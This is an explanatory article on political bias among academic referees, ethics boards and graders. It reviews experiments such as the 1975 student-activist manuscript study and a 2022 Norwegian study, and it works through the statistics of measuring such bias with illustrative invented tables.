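# Political bias among referees and peer reviewers

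## How research is refereed and how political bias can be measured

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a funder pays for it or a university committee allows it to begin. The researchers who judge the work are called referees, or peer reviewers. Critics have accused them of being slow, missing errors and deferring to famous names. Critics have also accused them of political bias, which here means marking a study down when its findings conflict with their own political views. This accusation comes up most often about universities in the United States, where liberals (in the American sense, people on the left) far outnumber conservatives, though a referee with any political views could be biased in this way.

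### From submission to decision

A journal's staff first check that a manuscript is complete, then pass it to an editor, often a working researcher in the same field. The editor can reject it at once or, if it looks promising, pick referees, commonly two or three. *Editorial process after submission*, a guide for authors from the science publisher BMC, lists expertise, experience and apparent conflicts of interest among the things an editor considers when choosing referees. Journals do not ordinarily ask referees how they vote.

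Each referee writes a report. Many journals also ask for criterion ratings, which are scores on single qualities such as the soundness of the method or the importance of the question. The referee then gives a verdict, an overall recommendation to accept the paper, send it back for revision or reject it. The editor weighs this advice, sometimes sides with one referee against another, and makes the final decision. A political preference could enter when the editor screens the manuscript or picks the referees, or when the referees evaluate the paper.

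Journals differ in whose names they hide during review. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for publishers, distinguishes four arrangements. In single anonymized review, the referees know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the referees are. In double anonymized review, neither knows who the other is, and in triple anonymized review, the editor doesn't know their names either. In the fourth arrangement, everyone can see everyone's name. Hiding authors' names can do a good deal to reduce bias toward prestigious authors. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes a computing conference where referees who could see names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors. Hiding names does much less to reduce political bias, because referees can still see a paper's finding and like or dislike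 it.

### What counts as political bias

A referee shows political bias when they judge otherwise identical work differently because of its political direction. Findings that agree with the referee's politics are congenial, and findings that conflict with them are uncongenial.

Suppose a study reports that a higher minimum wage caused no job losses, and a referee objects that the data come from only two counties. If she would have made the same objection had the study found heavy job losses, her disagreement is about method, even if she is harsh or wrong. If she would have accepted the two-county data in that case, her judgement is biased, even if the objection is sound. A valid criticism doesn't show that a referee is impartial, because a motivated reader can find some weakness in nearly every study.

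Disagreement between referees does not prove bias either. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments and audits inside working review systems, Boudreau (2026) argues that even well-qualified referees should often disagree, because specialists with different training will notice different features of a manuscript. He also points out that referees seldom rerun an analysis and instead judge whether a result is plausible, partly by its fit with what the field already knows. A referee may therefore have good reasons to doubt a surprising finding, but to an outsider this doubt can look much like dislike of the finding.

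Researchers can compare a referee's marks with other marks, but they have no correct mark to measure bias against. Boudreau stresses that true scientific quality cannot be observed at the time of review, and Aczel and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for the quality of a review.

The comparison only makes sense for some subjects. Honeycutt and Jussim (2023) sharply criticize their own discipline in the chapter *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, but concede that nobody's politics should affect a paper on the neuroscience of smell. In *It's finally out*, a summary of an article he wrote with five colleagues, Haidt (2015) places the risk of bias mainly in research on topics such as race, gender, inequality and the environment, and in research on conservatives.

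### Why acceptance rates prove little

Comparing acceptance rates is the obvious test for political bias, but it can't separate bias from other causes. Suppose a journal accepts 20 per cent of papers with left-leaning conclusions and 10 per cent of those with right-leaning ones. Biased referees would produce that pattern, but so would a difference in the quality of the papers, or researchers sending their best right-leaning work elsewhere. The two sets of papers may also have gone to different referees, some stricter than others. Boudreau's general point is that papers and referees are never matched at random, because authors choose their journals and editors choose their referees, so outcomes can differ without any bias.

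A journal's referees may be biased even if it accepts left-leaning and right-leaning papers at equal rates. If researchers expect referees to be hostile to right-leaning papers, they may submit only their strongest ones, which could be accepted as often as left-leaning papers even though referees penalize them.

The same problem affects older work on the standing of authors. In *Sociology of refereeing*, Zuckerman and Merton (1971) studied the archives of the *Physical Review* for 1948 to 1956. They found that younger physicists had a better chance of acceptance than older ones, and that the establishment did not seem to favour its own members. They concluded that referees were separating good papers from bad. That may well be right, but favouritism towards young authors would also have raised their chance of acceptance.

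### One manuscript, two findings

In a matched-manuscript experiment, the researcher avoids this problem by writing two versions of one manuscript, with the same introduction, method and sample but opposite findings, and sending each referee one version at random. A team did this in 1975 with a manuscript about student activists. Random assignment spreads strict and lenient referees, and experts and people who barely know the topic, roughly equally across the two versions, so with enough referees a difference in average marks must come from the finding. Criterion ratings are especially useful here because if referees rate the method lower in one version even though both describe it in identical words, the method cannot be the reason.

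The design has a weakness that adding more referees will not fix. Boudreau warns that the qualities of a real paper are related, so changing the results while keeping the text produces a somewhat artificial paper. Reversing a finding may also make it more surprising or less consistent with the literature cited in the introduction. Referees might then give one version a lower mark because they find it less plausible, rather than because of their politics.

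It therefore matters a great deal which difference a researcher reports. In this invented example, equal numbers of liberal and conservative referees rate two versions of a manuscript on a 7-point scale.

| | Left-congenial version | Right-congenial version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal referees | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Conservative referees | 4.2 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Average of both groups | 4.6 | 4.3 | +0.3 |

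The average gap between versions is 0.3 points in favour of the left-congenial one, which looks like a slight tilt to the left if reported alone. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of the finding depends on who is reading, is nearly five times as large. It is the difference between the two groups' gaps, 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4 points.

Only the interaction measures whether the penalty depends on the referee's own views. Suppose both groups had given the left-congenial version 4.6 and the other 4.3. The average gap would still be 0.3, but the interaction would be zero. Conservatives would be marking down the conservative finding as much as liberals do, so the referees' politics would be a poor explanation for the gap. Perhaps that version clashed with earlier research or was less well written. The average can also hide bias. If liberals and conservatives each favoured their own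 side by 0.7, the average gap would be zero but the interaction would be 1.4.

Boudreau makes a related criticism of a well-known 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney varied the results of a manuscript on a disputed question about rewards and motivation. Some referees probably preferred the result that contradicted the paper's hypothesis. Boudreau argues that a reader who doesn't know what each referee believed beforehand could take higher marks for either result as a sign of bias.

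Even a clear interaction does not establish which group is more biased. In the invented table, liberals show the larger gap, but if the left-congenial version deserved a score 0.3 points higher, both groups would have strayed from the fair difference by the same 0.7 points. Researchers also can't randomly assign referees' politics as they can manuscripts, so conservative referees may differ from liberal ones in age, field or training, and any of these might account for part of the 1.4-point interaction.

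Then there is the matter of numbers. If every referee in the example were liberal, the study would yield a gap of 1.0 and no way to tell whether conservatives would have shown the same gap. A handful of conservatives hardly helps. Suppose that 100 referees take part, that each group splits evenly between the versions, and that marks within each of the four cells have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the interaction, meaning its typical sampling error, is then

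1.5 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄),

where each n is the number of referees in one cell. With fifty liberals and fifty conservatives this comes to 0.6, and the 95 per cent interval around 1.4 runs from about 0.2 to 2.6. With ninety liberals and ten conservatives it comes to 1.0, and the interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.4. The same effect is now indistinguishable from nothing. Recruiting another thousand liberals would barely change that, because the five conservatives in each cell contribute 0.95 by themselves.

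### The political makeup of academic fields

The larger a field's majority of one political leaning (its ideological skew), the harder it is to find referees on both sides. Shaw and Siddiqi (2026), in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, reviewed 24 US studies from 2012 to 2025 for Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for viewpoint diversity in universities. Sixteen of the studies asked professors to describe their politics. The others relied on voter registration, campaign donations or social media activity.

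In the broadest survey of how faculty describe their own politics, a weighted survey of more than 20,000 full-time faculty in 2016–17, about 60 per cent called themselves liberal or far left, 28 per cent middle of the road and 12 per cent conservative. The 2022–23 results were similar, at 56, 32 and 13 per cent, though too few institutions took part for the organizers to weight them. The main worry with such surveys is that people who answer may differ politically from those who don't. Only 7 per cent of the faculty approached in a 2025 survey of research universities responded, and a follow-up in an older study found that people who had not replied were slightly more conservative than those who had.

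Official records avoid non-response but have other problems. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) matched salary lists from 33 leading state universities to voter files. They used party registration in 24 states and, in the other nine, the party primary in which a professor had voted. At the average university, 41 per cent of faculty were Democrats and 12 per cent Republicans, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. But 18 per cent belonged to neither party and 29 per cent were not on the register (some of them foreign citizens), so the ratio leaves out nearly half the faculty. Shaw and Siddiqi criticise party ratios in general for this omission and observe that the most rigorous studies tend to find the smallest imbalance.

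Fields differ far more than the overall figures suggest. Baum and colleagues put the Democratic share at 35 per cent in engineering and 63 per cent in history, with Republicans at 15 per cent or less in every field. Shaw and Siddiqi cite a 2021 study of party registration at top-ranked institutions, in which Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 42 to 1 in anthropology, 27 to 1 in sociology, 4.5 to 1 in chemistry and 3 to 1 in economics. Fields rank similarly when academics describe their own politics. Among social scientists at research-intensive universities, fewer than 1 per cent of anthropologists placed themselves on the right, compared with 13 per cent of economists. In a 2012 survey of social and personality psychologists, 6 per cent called themselves conservative. Votes can look even more lopsided, as in a survey cited by Honeycutt and Jussim in which social psychologists had preferred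 Barack Obama to Mitt Romney by 75 to 1.

Evidence on whether the skew is growing is mixed. Haidt reports that the ratio of left to right in academic psychology was 4 to 1 or less before the 1990s and rose to about 12 to 1 within about twenty years. Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left' Than Bernie* (2026), a magazine report on research by David Primo, describes a sample of faculty donors whose middle half had come to hold almost identical positions. But donors are a poor guide to other faculty, since Baum and colleagues found that 40 per cent of Democratic faculty gave to campaigns and only 27 per cent of Republican faculty did. At Harvard, the student newspaper's survey of arts and sciences faculty found that 1 per cent were conservative in 2022 and 10 per cent in 2025.

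A field can be politically lopsided without being biased. Shaw and Siddiqi note that liberals may simply be more drawn to academic careers. Honeycutt and Jussim, however, think the mutual checking that science relies on begins to fail on political topics when a field's political ratio reaches about 3 to 1, though they call that threshold a guess. Counting professors can't show whether a field is biased, and the skew also makes it harder to run the experiment that could. If 6 per cent of social psychologists are conservative, a researcher who wanted fifty conservatives would need a random sample of more than 800 social psychologists, all willing to take part. In anthropology, the sample would have to exceed 5,000. The alternatives are to compare strong liberals with moderate ones, which provides no data on conservatives, or to recruit students or members of the public, who do not referee for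 journals.

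## Experiments with politically opposed versions of one study

Researchers who discuss political bias in refereeing still cite a 1975 experiment in which referees judged a study of student activists. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, call it the classic study. A Norwegian team published a similar experiment in 2022. In both, referees preferred the version that suited left-leaning views, but the study's finding affected different marks in each experiment, and neither shows how conservative referees would have behaved.

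### Student activists in 1975

For *Publish or Politic*, Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975) wrote two versions of a brief research report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. According to Borjas and Breznau's summary, the activists had occupied a campus building and the comparison group came from the same student population. The second version swapped the labels for activists and non-activists in the results and discussion, so one version reported that the activists were healthier and the other that they were less healthy.

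Swapping the labels gives a cleaner comparison than rewriting the results, because both versions report a difference of the same size, from the same number of students, at the same level of statistical significance. A referee who prefers clear results to null ones has no reason to favour either version.

The referees were psychologists, some more liberal and some less, and each group included specialists in the area and non-specialists. Including both was sensible because specialists are better equipped to judge a paper on its merits but also more likely to have a settled opinion about what it should find.

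The team did not tell the referees that the experiment was about politics and let them believe it was testing the usefulness of a closed-ended evaluation form, one with set answers. This gave the referees a reason to fill in every rating without wondering why anyone wanted it. But it also meant that they were not deciding whether a real submission would be published, and people may rate a paper differently when nothing depends on the rating. They might be more careless, or feel less need to keep an unwelcome paper out of print.

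The referees rated how publishable the manuscript was and how well it met specific criteria of scientific quality. According to Honeycutt and Jussim, the more liberal referees thought the manuscript more publishable in the version where the activists were healthier. They also rated the statistical analyses in that version as more adequate, although both versions used the same analyses. The less liberal referees showed no such bias.

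Abramowitz and colleagues were more cautious. They concluded that a referee's politics "sometimes" bias the verdict on a paper with social import, and they described the results for the separate criteria as largely null. The two accounts are compatible if the rating of the statistics showed a clear difference and the other ratings showed little. One such difference is weak evidence by itself. Suppose politics affects none of the ten criteria on a form. If a researcher tests each at the usual 5 per cent level, and the ratings are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look biased. One person's ratings usually rise and fall together, which lowers the chance somewhat, but it stays well above 5 per cent.

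The verdicts showed bias even though most of the criterion ratings held steady. Two referees can agree that a sample was large enough and a measure sound, yet disagree about whether the paper should be published, because they weigh its strengths and weaknesses differently or find the question more or less interesting or important. One interpretation is that the liberal referees mostly saw the same paper in both versions but were more forgiving of it when they liked the answer. Abramowitz and colleagues pointed to ego involvement, the referee's personal stake in the issue, as the link between politics and the verdict.

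The less liberal referees in the 1975 experiment were not conservatives, and Honeycutt and Jussim note that the team identified no conservative referees. The results therefore fit equally well with the explanation that bias grows with distance from the political centre in either direction and the explanation that only liberals are biased. Moderates would show little bias under both explanations, but conservatives would favour the version in which activists were less healthy only under the first.

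Psychologists disagree about how political bias differs between liberals and conservatives. *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research* (Honeycutt and Jussim, 2020) describes a 2019 conference session on whether the two groups are biased in similar ways or conservatives are more biased. Honeycutt and Jussim complain that nobody there raised a third possibility, that people on the left are more biased. The 1975 experiment can't support any of these three positions because it had no conservative referees.

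Because the experiment had only two versions, it also can't show whether a gap between them came from liberals marking down the unflattering one, marking up the flattering one, or both. A third version with the results removed would have helped by showing what the same referees thought of the study before they knew its results.

### The popular version of the experiment

*The real war on science*, a 2016 essay in the magazine City Journal arguing that the left has harmed science more than the right, gives a simpler account of this experiment. It describes 75 psychologists refereeing a paper on the mental health of left-wing student activists. According to the essay, as reprinted on the website The Aquila Report, liberal referees were more likely to recommend the paper when it favoured the activists. When the conclusion went the other way, "they quickly found problems with its methodology."

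The claim about recommendations is accurate. The claim about methodology has some support, because the more liberal referees rated the statistics lower in the unflattering version, but it leaves out the largely null results on the other criteria. It also suggests that referees looked for flaws and wrote them down, when they were filling in a form with set answers. The published summary of the results does not report how quickly referees raised objections.

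The figure of 75 is also doubtful. The 1975 abstract doesn't give the number of referees, and neither do Honeycutt and Jussim or Borjas and Breznau in their descriptions of the experiment. But *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) had 75 journal reviewers, who did mark down the method of a paper with unwelcome results, though on a question that was not political. Scholars cite the two experiments together, as *Political Bias is Tenacious* (Ditto, 2015) does, and someone could easily confuse their details. This is only a guess, since both teams could have recruited 75 people.

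A bigger problem is that the essay uses the experiment to present confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe what agrees with one's existing beliefs, as a threat to science "peculiar to the Left". The experiment had no conservative referees, so it can't show that a bias is peculiar to liberals. The lopsided politics of many fields do give some support to the essay's broader argument that liberal academics rarely meet critics who disagree with them.

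### Dialogue meetings and robots in Norway

Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations*, used a similar design on immigration. They asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate two fictitious studies. The first was a randomised trial of dialogue meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Each respondent was randomly assigned to read that the meetings had made participants' attitudes either more or less liberal. The second was a qualitative study of robots in elderly care, included as a politically neutral topic.

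The two conclusions of the trial correspond to rival theories about majorities and minorities. Contact theory predicts that people become more tolerant of a group when they meet its members, while conflict theories emphasise competition and friction. Finseraas and colleagues regard contact theory as left-liberal in its assumptions and implications. In a later talk, *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen* ("Ideological biases in (social insurance) research"), Finseraas identifies these as the beliefs that opposition to immigration comes mainly from prejudice, which contact will dissolve, and that social programmes work. The less liberal conclusion therefore challenged two left-leaning beliefs. A respondent might have disliked it out of sympathy for refugees or out of faith in public programmes, and the experiment doesn't separate these motives.

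Respondents rated the trial as lower in quality and less important when it concluded that attitudes had become less liberal. The conclusion made no difference to their ratings of the robot study. Finseraas interprets the lower ratings of the trial as respondents judging the quality of the research by its conclusion, which is irrelevant to that quality.

A study's result may not always be irrelevant to judging it, since, as Boudreau argues, referees can reasonably take a surprising result as a hint that something went wrong. That defence is weaker here because the respondents were rating the quality and relevance of the research design. Whether a randomised trial is a good way to study dialogue meetings does not depend on how the trial turns out. The lower rating for importance is also hard to justify. If a well-meant programme makes people less tolerant, a government has at least as much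 reason to want to know as if it had succeeded.

The robot study makes the political explanation more believable, since a difference that appears for immigration but not for elderly care is unlikely to come from general habits in how reviewers score papers. However, the studies differed in method as well as in politics. The immigration study was a randomised trial and the robot study was qualitative, and researchers may react less to the conclusions of qualitative work. Finding an effect on one topic and none on the other also does not establish that the effects differ, because a smaller effect on the robot study could easily have been missed. The stronger test is to estimate the difference between the two effects, with its own margin of error.

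The use of robots doesn't rule out a non-political explanation. Social scientists may have learned in their training that contact usually improves attitudes, and so found the opposite result less believable, whatever their politics. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the interaction test described earlier, but Finseraas and colleagues report the difference between the two versions for all respondents together.

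That average probably reflects mostly the judgement of left-leaning researchers. Finseraas reports that 82 per cent of Norwegian social scientists support Labour, the Socialist Left, the Greens or the Red Party, compared with 44 per cent of the electorate. Only 17 per cent disagree that immigration policy should be more liberal, compared with 47 per cent of the population. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a field with these politics gives an advantage to conclusions the left finds congenial, but weaker evidence that each researcher favours their own side.

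In the 1975 American experiment, the study's finding affected referees' verdicts but not most of their ratings on individual criteria, whereas in Norway it affected ratings of quality. The wording of the questions might account for this difference. Referees can include almost any misgiving in a rating of "quality", while a narrow question about one feature of a study leaves less room. If so, more specific forms would reduce bias in the ratings, though not necessarily in the verdict. The two experiments also differed in country, subject and era, so they can't establish this explanation. A single experiment could test it by randomly assigning referees to the broad form or the narrow one.

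### Is the evidence too small, old and unreplicated?

Honeycutt and Jussim anticipate the objection that the studies are few, their effects are modest, one is decades old and none has a replication. They based their case on the 1975 experiment and two studies of other kinds, but not the Norwegian one, and they concede that all three effects were modest. They answer that each study still found some bias, and that biased evaluation is only one of several ways politics can distort research, so a modest effect at this stage doesn't imply a modest effect overall.

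The first answer is hard to reconcile with their own account of psychology. In the same chapter they put the success rate of preregistered replications in psychology at around 50 per cent, and add that nobody knows which half of the untested studies would replicate. They also report that registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, yield fewer than half as many statistically significant findings as ordinary articles. Those figures should make readers doubt a 1975 experiment with a significant result and no replication. Three published studies that all found an effect are also weaker evidence if studies that found none were harder to publish.

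An experiment's age matters because the political meaning of its topic can change. In 1975 the campus occupations were recent, and a psychologist might well have had colleagues or students who took part. A manuscript about them would provoke weaker feelings today, while one about immigration or gender might provoke stronger ones. Honeycutt and Jussim say that replication is "long overdue", to see whether the pattern still holds and to try other topics.

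The Norwegian experiment found a difference in the same direction as the 1975 result, in another country, on another topic and almost half a century later, which makes it less likely that the 1975 result was a fluke. It isn't a strict replication, because it used a different manuscript and different ratings, and its main result does not separate respondents by their politics. Borjas and Breznau described only these two experiments when they summarised experiments on ideological bias in peer review in January 2026.

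Both experiments are also limited because each tested political bias with a single manuscript. Recruiting more referees would make the result for that manuscript more precise, but it wouldn't show whether another manuscript would produce the same gap. The report on activists may have been unusually provoking, or the idea that dialogue meetings backfire unusually hard to believe. A more convincing experiment would use a dozen pairs of manuscripts on different topics, including some in which the left-congenial finding is surprising. If liberal referees still preferred the congenial version in those pairs, plausibility would be a poor explanation for their preference.

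Another line of research keeps a claim the same and varies the person it is attributed to. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, used this approach with economists and found that the results differed by gender, country, research area and country of doctorate, in patterns they consider consistent with ideological bias. The approach avoids one weakness of matched manuscripts, since no finding has to be reversed and plausibility stays constant. It introduces another, because a famous name carries authority as well as a political reputation, and economists may defer to the authority while caring little about the politics. It also cannot show how referees respond to an unwelcome finding, so it does not replicate either experiment.

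How much a small effect matters depends on how a journal uses referees' marks. Suppose a journal accepts the top 10 per cent of submissions, and marks follow a bell curve. If referees take a fifth of a standard deviation off every paper with a politically uncongenial finding, and the mark needed for acceptance stays the same, the acceptance rate for those papers falls to about 7 per cent. Most statisticians would call that a small effect, yet those papers would lose nearly a third of their acceptances. Adding more referees would not help much if they all leaned the same way, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between referees. The fifth of a standard deviation is illustrative, and the real penalty may be larger or smaller.

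### What a lopsided field can hide

Honeycutt and Jussim's main reply is that when nearly everyone in a field leans the same way, political views vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Their extreme example is a field made up entirely of Marxists who read every result as a reason to smash the bourgeoisie. The bias is total, but the correlation between politics and interpretation is effectively zero because there are no non-Marxists to compare them with. They conclude that almost any estimate of political bias in social psychology will be too low.

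Their real example is a 2018 survey in which the psychologists David Buss and William von Hippel asked more than 300 social psychologists about evolutionary explanations of behaviour, such as whether well-known sex differences might be primarily genetic. Political views correlated at about 0.20 with the answers to each of three questions about sex differences. But the respondents ranged only from the centre to the far left, so the correlation across a full political spectrum might be higher.

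There is a standard formula for estimating how much higher. If r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is how many times wider the spread of views is in the broad group, the correlation in the broad group should be

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r at 0.20, doubling the spread gives 0.38 and tripling it gives 0.52. The argument is statistically sound, and the correction could be large. But it assumes that the trend among moderates and leftists continues in a straight line among conservatives, which no one has observed. The formula also only magnifies an existing correlation, so it would leave a correlation of zero unchanged.

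The survey recorded what psychologists believe about sex differences, and they can disagree about that because of their training or how they read the evidence. A correlation of 0.52 between politics and belief would not show whether anyone marks a paper down for its conclusion.

The argument does not carry over to matched-manuscript experiments in the way Honeycutt and Jussim suggest. Such an experiment compares two versions of a paper, so it can detect a bias that every referee shares. If referees in the all-Marxist field received two versions of one study, one of them flattering to the bourgeoisie, they would presumably give them very different marks.

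The table below shows the contrast, using invented numbers. As in the earlier example, liberal referees favour the left-congenial version by 1.0 points and conservatives favour the other by 0.4. Only the share of conservatives changes. For the correlation, liberals and conservatives are assumed to differ by one standard deviation in how they judge some political question. The last column shows how many referees a researcher would need to measure the interaction with equal precision, as a multiple of the number needed in an evenly split field.

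| Conservative share | Correlation of politics with judgement | Average gap between versions | Relative number of referees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 17% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 6% | 0.23 | 0.92 | 4.4 |
| 4% | 0.19 | 0.94 | 6.5 |

As conservatives disappear and each remaining referee's bias stays the same, the correlation shrinks by more than half, as Honeycutt and Jussim say it would. The average gap between versions triples because there are fewer conservatives to offset it.

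In surveys, political skew can make bias look smaller than it is. In an experiment that reports the average gap, like the Norwegian one, skew makes the gap larger, and that gap is a fair measure of what authors in the field would face. In the 1975 experiment, the missing conservatives may have reduced the contrast between the two groups of referees, but they didn't affect how far the more liberal referees favoured the flattering version, so restriction of range can't explain a modest gap among those referees.

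Skew does make it hard to tell whether politics or plausibility caused the gap in these experiments, because there are so few conservatives to compare with liberals. The 4 per cent in the table is the proportion of conservatives that Honeycutt and Jussim report among members of the main professional society for social and personality psychologists. At that proportion, the comparison would need more than six times as many referees as in an evenly split field. The 17 per cent matches the share of Norwegian social scientists who oppose a more liberal immigration policy, and at that share the comparison would need fewer than twice as many referees as in an evenly split field. Based on the shares of right-leaning academics given earlier, American economics would need a little over twice as many, and anthropology more than 25 times as many.

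## Experiments on ethics committees and graders

The referees in the 1975 and 2022 manuscript experiments were judging finished studies, and no real author lost a publication because of their ratings. Other researchers have tested academics who make different decisions: ethics committees that can stop a study before it begins, graders of student essays, and professors who receive enquiries from prospective graduate students. Ethics committees were markedly harder on politically sensitive research in a 1985 experiment, but later experiments on grading and graduate admissions found little or no political bias.

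### What an ethics committee may consider

American universities have committees called institutional review boards, or IRBs, which must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. In *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, Honeycutt and Weiss write that the federal government set up the system after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board is supposed to check that participants give informed consent, that the benefits of the research justify its risks, and that burdens and benefits are shared fairly.

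Under federal rules, boards also should not count a study's possible effects on public policy among its risks. This makes a board easier to test for bias than a journal referee, since nobody knows the correct mark for a manuscript. Two proposals that treat their participants identically expose them to much the same danger, so a board should have little reason to approve one and refuse the other, although it could expect less benefit from testing a hypothesis it thinks far-fetched.

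Ethics boards are inconsistent even when politics is not involved. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1982 experiment in which Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three proposals to 32 boards at universities with medical colleges. All three proposals had serious ethical problems, flawed designs and incomplete consent forms. Of the 22 boards that took part, a substantial number approved the flawed designs, and those that objected to the consent forms did not consistently identify the same deficiencies. Two boards can therefore reach opposite decisions about a politically charged proposal for reasons unrelated to its politics, so a researcher needs many boards to distinguish political bias from ordinary inconsistency.

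### Discrimination proposals in 1985

Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985), in *Human subjects review, personal values, and the regulation of social science research*, sent proposals to about 150 university ethics boards. The proposals treated participants alike but had different research aims. Some concerned discrimination against minorities, others concerned discrimination against white men (often called reverse discrimination), and the rest made a politically neutral comparison. The team also varied whether a proposal contained an ethical problem, such as deceiving participants.

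Varying the ethical problems was useful because a board that dislikes a topic can cite any deception in the proposal, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the objection was sincere. When the proposal has no such problem, the board must approve it or find another reason to reject it.

Boards were about twice as likely to reject the politically sensitive proposals as the neutral ones. The main reason they gave for rejecting the sensitive proposals was the political impact the findings might have, which the rules told them to disregard. This is unusually direct evidence, because referees who dislike a conclusion seldom state this as their objection.

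This result concerns sensitive topics in general, but people often merge it with a separate claim that boards were harder on studies of discrimination against white men than on studies of discrimination against minorities. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, emphasise the second claim, reporting that boards approved the reverse-discrimination proposals less often and likening this to the 1975 manuscript experiment. Blanck (1993), writing with Ceci and others, instead cites the experiment among criticisms of boards as overzealous gatekeepers, a complaint that a researcher of any politics might make.

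An ethics board might penalize sensitive topics out of caution rather than partisanship, rejecting any study likely to bring angry letters, a lawsuit or a newspaper story, whichever side the results would please. Honeycutt and Weiss mention surveys in which many researchers said boards seemed more concerned with protecting themselves or the university from liability than with protecting participants. Such caution would still harm research on discrimination, but it would hold back both left-congenial and right-congenial work.

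The evidence for the penalty on sensitive topics is also statistically stronger. To illustrate with invented rejection rates, suppose that 150 boards each judge one proposal, with fifty boards per topic.

| Comparison | Rejection rates | Gap | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensitive topics against the neutral one | 50% and 25% | 25 points | 10 to 40 points |
| Reverse discrimination against discrimination against minorities | 55% and 45% | 10 points | −10 to 30 points |

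With that many boards, a doubling of the rejection rate stands out, but a 10-point difference between the two sensitive topics could easily be chance. The political gap would have to reach about 20 points before the interval excluded zero. Proposals without ethical problems provide the cleanest test. If they made up half the total and the researcher looked only at them, the interval around a 10-point gap would run from about −18 to 38.

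Even a firm difference between the two discrimination topics would not show the boards' motive. Boards decide as groups, so researchers can't classify them as liberal or conservative as easily as they can individual referees, which makes it harder to check whether the penalty depends on members' own views. The same rejection could have come from liberal members who disliked the idea of reverse discrimination, or from members with no strong opinion who expected their colleagues to dislike it or worried about embarrassing a university that had an affirmative action programme.

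Honeycutt and Weiss call the 1985 result "tentative", even though they are unsympathetic to the boards. That seems right for a single experiment from forty years ago, though I think the finding about political direction is more tentative than the one about sensitive topics.

It is also unclear how often anything similar happened to real proposals, because boards rarely refuse research outright. According to the National Academies' summaries, one teaching hospital's board considered 168 new proposals in a year and disapproved none, although it deferred 13, four of which researchers eventually dropped. In a 1987 survey, heads of political science departments reported 159 proposals cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes and none denied. These figures don't rule out bias, because a board can wear researchers down with delays and demands for revision, and researchers who expect trouble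 may never submit a proposal.

### How the press retold the experiment

Many readers saw the 1985 experiment credited to the wrong people. The Week's *How academia's liberal bias is killing social science* reported on a draft of an article by Duarte, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. According to the magazine, they had themselves sent test studies to "peer-review boards", which rejected the ones that went against the liberal worldview but not the ones that agreed with it.

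Ceci and colleagues had run the experiment about thirty years earlier on ethics boards, which do not decide what journals publish. The boards were reviewing proposals, which had hypotheses but no findings yet. The magazine also described a difference in approval rates as if every study in one group had been rejected and every study in the other accepted, and it left out the neutral proposals. A reader who sees both versions could easily mistake them for two experiments, a classic study of ethics boards and a recent study of journals.

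Ceci and Williams (2015) posed a thought experiment in *The psychology of psychology*, a commentary on the published article. They imagined ethics boards, funders and journal reviewers who filter research by their political values while citing scientific standards such as rigour, and asked whether their decisions would change if someone recast the same work to highlight the opposite values. Ceci's 1985 experiment had tested a version of this question on ethics boards, but testing it on funders and journals would require separate experiments.

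### Grading student essays

In *Fair and Balanced?*, Musgrave and Rom (2015) tested experimentally for partisan bias in the grading of political science essays and concluded that grading was not polarized. They were testing a claim by critics of universities that marks depend on the instructor's politics, the student's politics or a clash between the two.

A common objection to studies of real grades is that conservative students may have learned to write what liberal professors want to hear, which would hide any bias. In posts quoted in Daily Nous' *Do Professors Penalize Conservative Students?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Sachs (not the economist) pointed out that the essays in Musgrave and Rom's experiment were not for credit, so conservative students had no incentive to pretend. But low stakes may also change how graders behave, as they may have changed how referees rated the 1975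 manuscript.

A null result is weak evidence against bias if its margin of error is wide. Suppose that 100 graders, half liberal and half conservative, each give one essay a mark out of 100. Half of each group gets a liberal essay and half a conservative one, and marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. If both groups take 2 points off essays from the other side, the interaction between the grader's politics and the essay's is 4 points. Its standard error is also 4 points, so the experiment would usually miss the bias. A 2-point penalty is a fifth of a standard deviation, which was enough to reduce acceptances of uncongenial papers by nearly a third in the earlier example of a selective journal. An experimenter can narrow the margin of error by having each grader mark several essays. To make a null result convincing, the experimenter would also report the largest bias consistent with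 the data.

Records of real grades also suggest that any penalty is small. Musa al-Gharbi (2019) describes a gap between liberal and conservative students of less than a tenth of a point on a 4-point scale, after adjustment for race, gender, socioeconomic status and admission test scores. Inside Higher Ed reports that Markus Kemmelmeier and two co-authors found no widespread relationship between students' politics and their grades, though liberal students seemed to get lower grades in some disciplines that conservative students favour. Neither finding establishes whether graders are biased, because students choose their courses and may differ in interest or effort.

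Professors' politics may affect grades for reasons unrelated to the opinions in a student's essay. Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, used voter registration to identify Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university. Republicans spread their grades more widely than Democrats did and gave lower grades to Black students relative to white ones. The wider spread could come from a belief about how sharply grades should separate strong students from weak ones, which would affect a chemistry exam as much as an essay on abortion.

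### Graduate admissions and grants

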